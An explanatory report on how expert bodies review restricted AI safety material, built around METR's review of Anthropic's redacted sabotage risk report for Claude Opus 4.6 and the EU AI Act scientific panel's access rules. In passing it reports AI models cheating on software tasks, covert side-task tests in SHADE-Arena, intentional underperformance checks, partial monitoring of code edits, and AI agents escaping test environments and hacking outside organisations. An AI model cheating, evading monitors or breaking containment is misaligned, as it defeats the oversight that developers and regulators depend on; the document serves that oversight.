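# How advisory bodies review restricted technical material their members cannot fully see

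## What restricted review is and who takes part

A restricted review is an expert assessment of a report, dataset or test result that only approved people may read. Governments have long commissioned such reviews of weapons research and intelligence, and AI companies now commission them for tests of their most powerful systems. The experts advise a separate decision-maker. Unlike in ordinary peer review, some of the reviewers, or the public that later reads their findings, must judge a claim without seeing all the evidence for it.

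In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* with five passages blacked out. The report argues, partly from test results, that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, is very unlikely to act on its own in ways that lead to a catastrophe. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, received the full text so that it could judge whether the argument held up. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", called several of the supporting arguments weak, and said that the hidden text had no large influence on its conclusions. Outsiders have to take that last point on trust because they cannot read the five passages.

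### Evaluations, system cards and risk reports

The AI industry calls the most capable current models "frontier" models. A California statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

A frontier AI evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers set the model tasks, keep a transcript of its work and score the outcome. In SHADE-Arena, which Anthropic used on Opus 4.6, the model gets an ordinary job together with a suspicious side task, and testers measure how often it completes the side task without attracting attention. Other tests rely on human judges. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biology experts tried their own scenarios on a version of the model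 that answers any request, even a harmful one, and then scored how much it would help a novice.

Developers publish many of these results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, commits it to a risk report every three to six months. Each report must set out how the models could cause disaster, the evidence on their capabilities, the protections in place, the danger that remains, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that danger. The Opus 4.6 report predates that schedule and covers only one kind of risk from one model. It examines eight pathways, including two in which the model might plant hidden weaknesses in code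 or tamper with its successors' training data.

Such an argument is hard to publish in full because the passages that would persuade a sceptic are often the ones an attacker or a competitor would most like to read. A developer has to describe its safeguards to show that they work, and it has to explain how it trained the model to show that training did not produce a dangerous one.

### Grounds for restriction

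Sponsors hold material back on four main grounds, which limit a reviewer in different ways.

A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security. Even an expert reviewer may read classified material only with both a clearance and a need to know, and cleared colleagues may not pass on what they have read to a reviewer who lacks either. People have long disagreed about which technical facts should be classified. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), a committee of scientists that advises the Pentagon, wanted to concentrate classification on work close to design and production, such as detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques. It also wanted to classify major weaknesses in operational systems, particularly before they were fixed. It thought the amount of classified technical information could shrink by perhaps as much as 90 percent,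 and it warned that secrecy could easily do more harm than good "by stifling critical discussion and review".

Hazardous technical detail consists of instructions someone could follow, such as a way to make a pathogen spread more easily, as in the H5N1 bird flu papers of 2012, or a working method for getting round a model's safeguards. It may carry no government marking. A sponsor can let a trusted reviewer read it under supervision, but including the method in a written review would help a malicious reader repeat the result as well as letting other scientists check it. A reviewer can therefore be convinced by the material but unable to show others why.

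To review trade secrets, a reviewer signs a nondisclosure agreement, reads the material and may not publish it. This ground for restriction deserves more suspicion than the others, since the company that owns the secret also has its claim under review. METR's case includes a small example. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor for the older model's good record to count in the new model's favour. METR had learned privately how scale and training had changed between the two, and thought the changes were plausibly too large for the comparison to give strong assurance. Before publication, it reworded this objection to reveal less about the changes. Readers therefore got the objection without its grounds, though METR also told them that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

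Tests and security systems can become less effective when their details are known. A test of an AI model loses its value once developers have trained the model on the questions or tuned it until it passes. For this reason, METR advised Anthropic not to use some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model has harmful aims, for any tuning. The problem is growing, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Similarly, when Anthropic listed its planned security controls in 2024, it kept the description general to avoid helping attackers. A reviewer who receives a test's score and description, but not its questions, cannot tell whether the questions measure what the test is supposed to measure.

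Redactions, which are passages removed or masked before a document is shared, do not always fit neatly into one category. Anthropic labelled four of its five redactions "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and wanted the public safety label to mention operational security as well. The labels matter because an outsider may have nothing else to judge the redaction by. Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic's own list of reasons for redaction includes personal privacy.

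### The people involved

The *sponsor* is the agency or company that asks for the review and controls access to the material. The *authors* wrote the restricted report or ran the tests. The reviewers sit on an *advisory body*, which may include both *cleared members*, whom a government has approved to read classified information, and uncleared members, who work from what the sponsor can release to them. A *secretariat* keeps the body's papers and passes messages between reviewers and authors. The *decision-maker* is the official or executive who decides whether to act on the advice.

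Bengio and colleagues gave most of these jobs to different people, although their report draws on published research and little of it needed to be kept confidential. The chair held final responsibility, and the writers had full discretion over the content. A panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations gave "technical feedback only". Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila formed the secretariat.

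At an AI company, the same organisation fills several of the roles. Anthropic's specialists draft the risk report, Anthropic controls who reads it, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Access also varies within the company. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and the rest of the regular staff receive a version with minimal redactions. METR worked with Anthropic's staff directly, in a shared chat channel and in comments on the draft. This method is quick, and METR got answers to more than two dozen questions. The two parties keep the record of the exchange themselves, whereas a government committee would have a secretariat to keep it.

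### How far the word "advisory" fits

In the U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of advisory committees*, Congress limited federal advisory committees to "advisory functions" unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. Such a committee may go by another name, such as task force, panel or board, as Marchsteiner notes in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

A standing government committee such as the Defense Science Board is a good example of an advisory body. It cannot decide the outcome, but because it is permanent, it can ask a year later what happened to its advice. A one-off expert panel also only advises, and it has less leverage because it disbands after reporting. The Board's task force on secrecy, for example, consisted of nine scientists who started late in 1969 and delivered their final report in July 1970. Their work ended with that report, which recommended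 a "general philosophy" and left the detailed steps to the Department of Defense.

A regulator's panel is formally advisory, but its advice carries more weight because the regulator can refuse a company's request. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, puts questions about new medicines to panels of outside specialists. It may decide against their vote, but it must decide, and the applicant cannot sell the drug without its approval.

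The word "advisory" fits a private evaluator under contract least well. METR could not stop Anthropic from doing anything, and Anthropic, during what both treated as a pilot, could have vetoed publication of METR's review. The review also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the redacted report on 10 February 2026, METR began its official review the next day, and METR (2026) presented the result on 12 March. By then the model had been public for weeks, and METR counted those uneventful weeks as part of its evidence that the risk was low. Its comments led Anthropic to revise the report and may affect later models. However, a private evaluator writes for the public as well as the client, and a critical review can embarrass a company in a way that a confidential memorandum to an agency cannot.

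### Levels of access

How much a reviewer's verdict is worth depends heavily on what the reviewer had in hand.

| Access | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Public summary | Whether the conclusion is clear and plausible |
| Redacted report | Whether the visible reasoning supports the conclusion, and roughly what is missing |
| Full report | Whether the hidden passages change the picture |
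| Underlying data | Whether the records and transcripts bear out the reported results |
| Freedom to run new tests | Whether the result survives conditions that the authors did not choose |

Even the full report can mislead reviewers. Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse on them than the published figures suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to complete covert side tasks, and slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in the other experiments. METR learned of these problems because its reviewers could ask questions, as no redacted passage described them.

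OpenAI gave outside assessors access to underlying data when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. To find out whether a malicious user could make the model dangerous in biology or hacking, OpenAI tried to retrain it that way itself. Over several weeks, it then showed the assessors the records of its test runs and the details of its method. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI preferred this to new outside tests because few organisations other than the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. That is a fair reason, but it meant that the assessors could criticise the experiment's design but had no results of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

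OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5. Testers working on biology and hacking could test the model with and without its safety measures. Several organisations could also read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, to look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

The levels are not strictly ordered, since anyone with access to a released model can test it without seeing confidential material. While measuring how long a software task each Claude model could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. METR had not checked the two models in identical ways, so the comparison is rough. Still, the finding contributed to one of METR's main doubts about Anthropic's case, and it did not depend on the restricted report.

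### Why sponsors ask people who cannot see everything

The simplest reason to use reviewers without full access is that few people have the right expertise, and the sponsor does not employ all of them. An expert on how a virus behaves in the laboratory, or on how a test of an AI model can go wrong, may have no clearance and not want one. A sponsor that accepts only reviewers with full access will sometimes have to exclude the best-qualified person.

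Outsiders also notice things that insiders have stopped noticing. OpenAI says it uses them partly to protect against "self-confirmation", and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that risk reports still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. METR's best catch of this kind came from comparing two public documents, which an uncleared reader could have done in an afternoon. In one, Anthropic had written that 0 of 16 surveyed employees believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In the other, the system card, Anthropic disclosed that three of the 16 had at first called this likely and two had thought it already possible, and that all five changed their answers after somebody followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up itself might have put pressure on them.

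The remaining motive is public trust, which is the most open to abuse because a respected reviewer's name lends a report credibility even if the reviewer read only half of it. Anthropic says it wants the public and its own staff to give outside reviewers' verdicts "significant weight". Its policy requires a full external review when a report both covers models that can automate AI research to a degree the policy defines and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board, or the trust that helps to oversee the company can each declare that the redactions are that heavy, but nobody outside Anthropic's own governance can.

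## Setting the question and deciding who may see what

A sponsor that wants a substantive review, and not just the use of its reviewers' reputations, has to decide before the review starts what question they will answer and what material they may read. Advisory bodies call the written question and its instructions the charge. The charge has to match the reviewers' access, because a question they could answer with all the records may be impossible to answer from a summary.

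### Writing a charge the panel can answer

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, later asked both companies for details, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported. Suppose the Commission handed the companies' written replies to a panel of experts, without the computer logs behind them, and asked:

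> Have the companies fixed the weaknesses that let their models escape?

The panel could not answer, because a "yes" would have endorsed a claim it had no means of checking. The companies' replies can describe only the escapes they noticed, and there may be others. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. She also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A company's description of a new safeguard also does not show that the safeguard works.

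The same replies are enough for a narrower version of the question:

> If the companies' accounts of these incidents are complete and accurate, would the changes they describe have prevented the incidents? Which missing record would most likely change your answer?

This version makes the assumption explicit and has the panel judge only the reasoning it can follow. But the official still won't know whether the weaknesses are gone. Somebody with the power to demand the logs has to test the assumption, and the charge should name that person. Otherwise the "if" in the panel's report is easily left out of the press release.

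A good charge also lists the documents the reviewers will receive and allows them to answer "we cannot tell", with a reason. Without that option, a panel with a deadline is likely to fall back on the conclusion of the material under review. The reviewers should also see the charge in draft, since they often know better than the sponsor what evidence a question needs. Members of US federal committees have particular reason to insist on this, because a designated federal officer must call or approve each meeting, must approve its agenda, and can end it, as PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees* summarises the law. The agency therefore has a large say in what the committee discusses as well as what it reads.

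### Clearing every member, a few or none

The sponsor can clear the whole panel, clear a subgroup that reports to the rest, or clear nobody and supply summaries. For classified material, clearing someone requires a government background check. For a company's secrets, it usually requires a nondisclosure agreement, which is much quicker. However, an expert who works for a competitor may be unable to sign one.

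Clearing every member produces the best discussion, because they can all argue about the same evidence and vote on what they have read. It is also the slowest arrangement, because background checks can take months and the panel has to wait for the last one or start without that member. The bigger problem is lost expertise, because some specialists do not want a clearance and foreign nationals often cannot get one. For example, the European Commission lists 60 members of the EU's scientific panel on AI, of whom ten are nationals of countries outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, including China, Egypt, Ukraine and the United States. A government that insisted on clearing every reviewer would probably have to do without several of them.

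Any rule about who may serve narrows the choice of experts. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, objected to the panel's national quotas before the Commission had chosen its members. The rules call for at least one expert from each member state, if a suitable candidate applies, and reserve four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU and EFTA countries. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had an expert in the most advanced AI, and he wanted people who had tested such models from outside the companies that build them. Adding a clearance requirement to such quotas would further shrink a small pool of candidates.

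Clearing only a subgroup avoids most of the delay and keeps the wider panel's expertise, but members who haven't read the material must trust those who have. The readers may tell their colleagues only what the government or company has agreed to release. If the material is classified, they must write their finding without the secret details and have an official check it before the others see it. They can report how the material affected their verdict without revealing its content, as METR did when it stated that the hidden text had no large influence on its view of Opus 4.6.

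Even a finding that short can reveal something about the restricted material. If a subgroup reports "no effect" in four reviews and then says nothing in the fifth, its colleagues will infer that the material had an effect this time. The sponsor and the readers should agree on the permitted answers before anyone opens the file. They might choose "strengthens the conclusion", "weakens it" and "leaves it unchanged", and the readers would promise always to give one of the three. A sponsor that refuses to allow "weakens it" has shown that it doesn't want an unfavourable finding, and the uncleared members should consider carefully whether to sign.

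Members without access to the restricted material can share information with those who have it more freely than they can receive it. An uncleared virologist can list what she would check in an experiment, and the members with access can check those things. They may be unable to tell her what they found, but her list still improves the review. The final report should state which members read the material, so that nobody assumes every signatory read it independently.

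Giving no panel member clearance is the fastest arrangement and leaves the panel free to publish. It works well for questions about method, such as whether a proposed test could detect a model that underperforms on purpose. If the answer depends on a fact the panel cannot see, the arrangement works badly, because the authors or the sponsor choose what goes into the summary the panel receives. The panel can find contradictions in that summary but will rarely discover an omission.

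When a question depends on restricted evidence, the subgroup is usually the least bad choice, provided it has more than one reader. A single reader has nobody to argue with about what the material means, and nobody else can correct their mistakes.

### Closed meetings and cleared members in the United States

The Federal Advisory Committee Act opens committee meetings to the public by default. Agencies must announce them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, unless the President decides otherwise for national security reasons. Interested people may attend, speak or file statements, subject to reasonable rules, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *5 U.S.C. § 1009*.

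A committee cannot close a meeting by itself. Under the US Code (2022), the President or the head of the agency to which the committee reports must decide that a portion of the meeting qualifies for closure, and must put the decision and its reasons in writing. The permitted grounds are listed in another statute, 5 U.S.C. § 552b(c). The two that matter most for restricted reviews cover properly classified matters of national defence or foreign policy, and trade secrets or confidential commercial information. There is no separate ground for unclassified hazardous detail, so an agency that wants to discuss it in private has to find another ground that fits.

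Closing a session to the public does not entitle uncleared committee members to stay, so the agency may have to exclude them too when the subject is classified. Dividing the agenda in advance helps, because all members can then discuss the method in an open session, leaving only the secret results for a closed one.

Closing a meeting suspends the Act's rules on public attendance and participation, but not its rule on minutes. The minutes must record who was present, describe the discussion and conclusions completely and accurately, and include copies of every report the committee received, issued or approved. The chair certifies that the minutes are accurate. Minutes that contain a classified report need the same protection as the report, so the public may wait a long time to read them. But an inspector with the right clearance can later use them to find out what the committee saw before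 it gave its advice. A committee that holds closed sessions must also report on its activities at least once a year, as informatively as the rules on withholding government records allow.

The National Academies, private institutions that federal agencies often hire for scientific studies, work under separate rules in 5 U.S.C. § 1014. An agency may not use an Academy committee's work if the agency managed or controlled the committee. The Academies must publish the names and short biographies of proposed members and let the public comment on them. They must also avoid conflicts of interest and promptly disclose any they cannot avoid.

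The Academy decides which meetings to close. Meetings where a committee gathers information from outsiders are open unless they would reveal material that the Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure. The committee may deliberate in private for any reason, but the Academy must then publish a brief summary that lists the members present, the topics discussed and the documents they received, leaving out exempt material. If the final report contains exempt material, the Academy publishes an abbreviated version. For a restricted review, the main advantage of this model is that the sponsor is not in the room while members deliberate. But the sponsor still controls access to its secrets, and the committee cannot order it to hand them over.

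A committee member with a clearance takes on personal duties. *Guidance on Clearance Holder Reporting and Training Requirements* (Schnare, 2023) explains them to outside members whose clearances the US Department of Commerce sponsored. These members must sign a standard nondisclosure agreement, Form SF-312, and take training at the start and every year after. They must also report certain events in their private lives, including foreign travel and financial anomalies, under a government-wide directive called SEAD 3. The nondisclosure obligations continue after a member leaves the committee.

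These duties also cause delays. Many outside members cannot reach the department's internal network, where it keeps its online training. The department offers the live course only once a quarter, so a member who has just missed it could wait almost three months. The department accepts other training only if its own security office provides it, and members who take the online course get no credit until they send in a signed certificate. These requirements are reasonable for people who will handle state secrets, but a secretariat that plans a ten-week review has to start the paperwork long before the first meeting.

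### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU has written a version of the subgroup arrangement into law. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. Members serve renewable two-year terms, sign a declaration of confidentiality, and may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule on contracts needs careful handling, because the outsiders with the most practice in reading companies' restricted material often gained that practice under contract with those companies.

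The panel cannot demand documents from a company directly. A request passes through the following steps.

1. The Commission, after consulting the panel's chair, may appoint a rapporteur, who leads a task, and two contributors. It considers their expertise and availability, as well as conflicts of interest and security concerns.
2. The rapporteur writes a request that states its purpose and names the people who would read the documents. The request must show that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from doing the task, and that it asks for no more than the task needs. At least a third of the panel's members must authorise it, which means 20 people when all 60 seats are full.
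3. The AI Office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the protection of trade secrets. It has two weeks from the receipt of a complete request. If it asks the rapporteur for more information, the request does not count as complete until that information arrives. A refusal must come with reasons.
4. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which may then send the company a formal request. The word "may" also appears in the AI Act itself, in the European Commission's *Article 91*, so even a well-founded request does not oblige the Commission to act. The company sends its reply to the Commission.
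5. Before seeing anything, the rapporteur declares that the information will serve only the stated purpose and describes how the readers will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.
6. The rapporteur and the contributors read the material through a secure system for a limited time. They can ask for an extension if they justify it.

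The test in the second step is easier to meet when the charge is precise. A rapporteur asked to "consider the risks of model X" will struggle to show that any one document is indispensable. But if the task is to decide whether a company's test could have missed a particular ability, the rapporteur can explain why the panel needs the test's design and results.

The procedure gives the AI Office a great deal of control. It helps to run the panel's secretariat, can turn down a request for documents and can later refuse to show them to the rapporteur. There is a reasonable case for this control, because firms will tell a regulator less if they expect its advisers to leak, and the Commission has a legal duty to protect companies' secrets. But the panel also exists to warn the AI Office about dangers it has overlooked, and if the office has overlooked a danger, it may not see why the panel needs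 the documents. The AI Office must report regularly on the requests and its decisions to the European AI Board, where the member states sit, so national governments would at least learn of repeated refusals.

As is common with subgroups, the other 57 members cannot see the material, because the regulation restricts access to the three readers. Its duty of confidentiality also makes no exception for conversations between members. The readers can give their colleagues a conclusion, but the regulation does not specify how much of their reasoning they may share. The panel could settle this in its rules of procedure, which it adopts in agreement with the secretariat.

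### The route of a qualified alert

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one when it has "reason to suspect" that the model poses a concrete, identifiable EU-wide risk or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Companies have extra duties for models that meet those conditions. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

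Members can begin work on an alert on their own initiative. The alert must give the facts, the reasons for concern and a contact point at the company, and it may include information the panel gathered itself. More than half of the members must vote for it, so a full panel needs 31 votes. The panel then sends the alert through a secure channel, and the AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it. The office can close the alert or use its enforcement powers, such as demanding information or evaluating the model. It must inform the European AI Board before taking any of these measures. If it goes ahead, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission.

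The vote is awkward when the case for an alert rests on restricted documents. If only the rapporteur and two contributors on a single task have read them, at least 28 of the 31 votes must come from members who have not. This is easier to defend because members need only "reason to suspect" a danger. Three trusted colleagues saying they found one can give a member that reason, but members would need far more evidence to establish that the model is dangerous. The panel can also send an alert without any restricted material, for instance based on published tests. This matters because if access were required first, the AI Office could block a warning by refusing the documents.

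### What the panel has done since its appointment

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). On 9 October they held a special meeting about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their early work on evaluations and several kinds of risk (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

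That is real influence, but there is no public sign that the panel has used its formal powers. The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions neither a qualified alert nor a request for documents authorised by a third of the members. The AI Office can ask a company for information on its own authority and invite the panel to suggest questions, but the regulation's access rules cover only information that the Commission obtained after a formal request from the panel. Members who only suggested questions cannot rely on those rules to see the answers.

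The reported dates differ slightly. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had sent its specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, which was in early November according to ECO's report of 9 November. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission approached the companies in October. An earlier round of more general questions to the largest companies may explain the difference. In December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If proceedings open, the panel will have a stronger argument that it needs to read those replies.

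### What Anthropic promises its reviewers

A private reviewer has no comparable statute and receives what the company offers. Under its current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises external reviewers an unredacted or minimally redacted copy of the risk report when the policy requires a full external review. It also says it will choose reviewers who know AI safety research, have reason to be candid and have no major conflicts of interest. The reviewers are to assess the company's reasoning publicly.

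In one respect this is more generous than the European procedure, because reviewers get access to the report whenever a review is required. They do not have to prove that each document is indispensable, collect the support of 20 colleagues or wait for an official to weigh their request against the need to protect trade secrets.

The weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether the redactions are heavy enough to trigger that duty. An outside expert who thinks the public version hides too much can complain but cannot start a review. Under the EU rules, by contrast, 20 panel members can back a request for documents the company would prefer to withhold, and the AI Office must at least give reasons if it refuses.

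The phrase "minimally redacted" is also open to interpretation, so an external reviewer could receive the ordinary employee's copy instead of the full text. Before signing, a reviewer should ask which version it will get, who decides on the remaining redactions, and whether it may publicly object to any of them. It should also ask for the right to question the authors. METR learned of the faults in the SHADE-Arena experiments through such questioning. Embedded assessors, who work inside a developer for a set period, can get closer to the underlying records.

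A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy, so legal duties may offer reviewers firmer support, at least in Europe. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that the AI Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them, and that the Commission has asked the largest companies how they do this. The companies have replied, and in November the AI Office was still analysing their answers.

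## Preparing a version that reviewers can use

Reviewers without access to the full text work from an edited version. The authors normally propose the cuts, because they know which details are dangerous or valuable, and the sponsor approves them. Both have an incentive to cut too much, since a leak would embarrass them and an overcautious cut rarely does. To get a usable version, the secretariat has to negotiate with them over whether to withhold each detail and how, because some methods leave reviewers with much more usable information than others.

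### Four ways to withhold a detail

The simplest method is to delete the restricted passages, as Anthropic did with all five in its Opus 4.6 report, leaving a footnote with the reason each time. One of the deleted passages was part of the argument that the model is too unreliable to have hidden a goal throughout its testing. The visible evidence includes mistakes with dates and accidentally deleted files. A reader can judge how much those mistakes prove, but cannot tell whether the missing text contains stronger evidence or a counterexample.

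Replacing a sensitive passage with a summary usually gives reviewers more to work with than deleting it. In a 2025 pilot sabotage risk report covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic redacted its reasons for ruling out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an older model. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered those reasons especially important and recommended summarizing them. The published version then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Readers learned what kind of evidence existed, but not the estimate itself. A better summary would also have given them a rough idea of what the evidence showed.

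Summaries can also be wrong. When METR reviewed part of a broader Anthropic risk report, also from February 2026, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. A reader who sees only the total cannot detect this kind of error, so someone who has the original and did not write the summary should compare the two before the reviewers start work.

Authors can also give a range instead of an exact figure. Anthropic reports that, for more than 90% of its employees, an automatic monitor checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands from its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic does not call these figures redactions and may only have rounded them, but a reviewer can still assume the worst case, 10%, and ask how much sabotage would go undetected. METR treated the coverage as 10% and recommended raising it to nearly 100%.

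This works only if the range limits how bad the figure could be for the authors' case. "At most 50%" would be useless, because it would be true even if there were hardly any monitoring. Reviewers also have to be careful about combining ranges. They cannot multiply 90% by 10% to find the share of all activity that the monitor checks, because the employees who opted out may use the tool more than their colleagues.

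If an exact figure is withheld, a range is better than a vague phrase. Anthropic had an AI model check the exercises used to train Opus 4.6 for any that might reward seeking power, and Anthropic reported that the check had failed to run on "a small minority" of them. METR learned privately that the figure was 4% and included it in its published review. Anthropic had the right to redact the review before publication but left the figure in, so the vague wording apparently hadn't protected anything.

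The remaining method is a separate restricted annex. It suits bulky material such as test transcripts, because the secretariat can restrict access to one document and let all the reviewers discuss the same main text. The main text must then mark every claim that depends on the annex, or readers will assume that the visible evidence supports the whole conclusion. The annex also needs an informative title. The contents list of Anthropic's broader February 2026 report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". Readers can see that an appendix exists, but not which of the report's conclusions depend on it.

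| Method | What it leaves the reviewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The argument on either side of the gap | The missing text could help or hurt the authors' case |
| Summary | The gist of the evidence | The reviewer depends on whoever wrote it |
| Range | A worst case to reason from | It fails if the limit is on the wrong side |
| Restricted annex | A complete main text | Readers may not notice which claims depend on it |

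### Marking the gaps

An unmarked deletion does more harm than a marked one of the same size. When a gap is marked, readers can reserve judgement on the paragraph around it and still rely on the rest. Readers who discover an unmarked cut have to doubt every page, while those who don't will take what remains for the whole argument. They may then praise the authors for clarity that came from removing the difficulties.

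In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred. METR had both the original and the edited version, so it could compare them and tell the public that the marks were complete. METR thought this valuable because it gave readers some assurance that the cuts did not affect other parts of the text. Outsiders who see only the edited version can't check this, so a secretariat should always give at least one reader both versions.

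Hiding the length of a gap causes a milder form of the same problem. The footnotes in the Opus 4.6 report show where each gap falls and why, but not its length, so the public cannot tell whether Anthropic removed half a sentence or three pages. METR described the 2025 redactions as "relatively small", but for the 2026 report it gave only the number of redactions.

There are sometimes good reasons to be vague about the length or place of a redaction. A black bar exactly as long as a supplier's name may help a competitor guess the name, and a gap beside a particular security measure shows a thief where to look. Rounding the length to "about two paragraphs" can address the first problem, and marking the section instead of the sentence can address the second. Neither problem justifies leaving the redaction unmarked.

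Redaction marks also cannot show what the authors never put in the draft. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. In the report it gave no score, explaining that it had not drawn out enough of the model's ability for the result to mean much. METR asked about the score and learned that it was low. Anthropic had redacted nothing, but outside readers were no better off than if it had. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out each item that it disclosed only in private. A secretariat can narrow this gap by asking the authors, before they start redacting, for a list of the tests they ran but did not report.

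### METR's four criteria

Anthropic asks everyone who reviews the full text, inside or outside the company, to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. For the 2025 pilot, it asked METR to use four criteria, which METR used again for Opus 4.6.

- **Scope:** What kind of material is missing, and how much of it?
- **Justification:** Does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gives in public?
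- **Balance:** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** Does the missing text matter to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

The criteria need separate answers because a redaction can do well on some and badly on others. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the effective compute estimate in 2025. It also said that this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions material to its assessment. A company can therefore have a good reason for a redaction that leaves outsiders unable to check the verdict.

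The materiality criterion is too narrow as METR words it. Suppose a redacted page holds the only evidence for a claim that METR accepts. The page would not count as material because it has no bearing on any disagreement, even though it is the page an outsider most needs. In both reviews, METR in practice answered the broader question of whether the hidden material had influenced its conclusions. An advisory body that borrows the criteria should add that question to them and ask whether a competent reader could reach the same verdict without the passage.

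### The five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

The February version of the report shows where each gap falls.

| Subject of the section | What the visible text argues | Anthropic's label |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on complex tasks | Opus 4.6 makes too many mistakes to have hidden a secret goal | Intellectual property |
| Tampering with training data | Automatic filters check much of the data, but not all of it | Intellectual property |
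| Sabotage at other AI developers | Similar risks arise when other developers use Claude for research | Intellectual property |
| Comparison with Opus 4.5 | The models are similar enough for experience with the older one to count | Intellectual property |
| Access to model weights | A second employee must approve requests for access | Public safety |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy.

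On scope, where the gaps fall matters more than how many there are. The first is in the argument that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden bad intentions from its testers, the only one of Anthropic's four main claims on which METR called its view "uncertain". METR's published objections concern matters that outsiders can also examine, such as how likely the model is to recognise artificial tests, so this gap is less suspicious than it looks. The gap in the comparison with Opus 4.5 is harder to dismiss, because METR disputed that comparison partly on the basis of private information, though it rated the dispute as minor.

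METR called the four intellectual property labels appropriate, including the one on a passage that was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic's introduction lists commercial sensitivity as a general ground for redaction, but Anthropic gave a less accurate reason in the footnote for this passage. METR did not say which passage it was. A reasonable guess is the one about other developers, since it may concern customers more than technology, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

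METR wanted the fifth label to mention operational security, which would have helped readers. "Public safety" on its own could refer to a finding that the model helps people build weapons. The gap follows a sentence about approving access to the weights, and with the longer label readers would have known that the missing passage concerned Anthropic's own defences.

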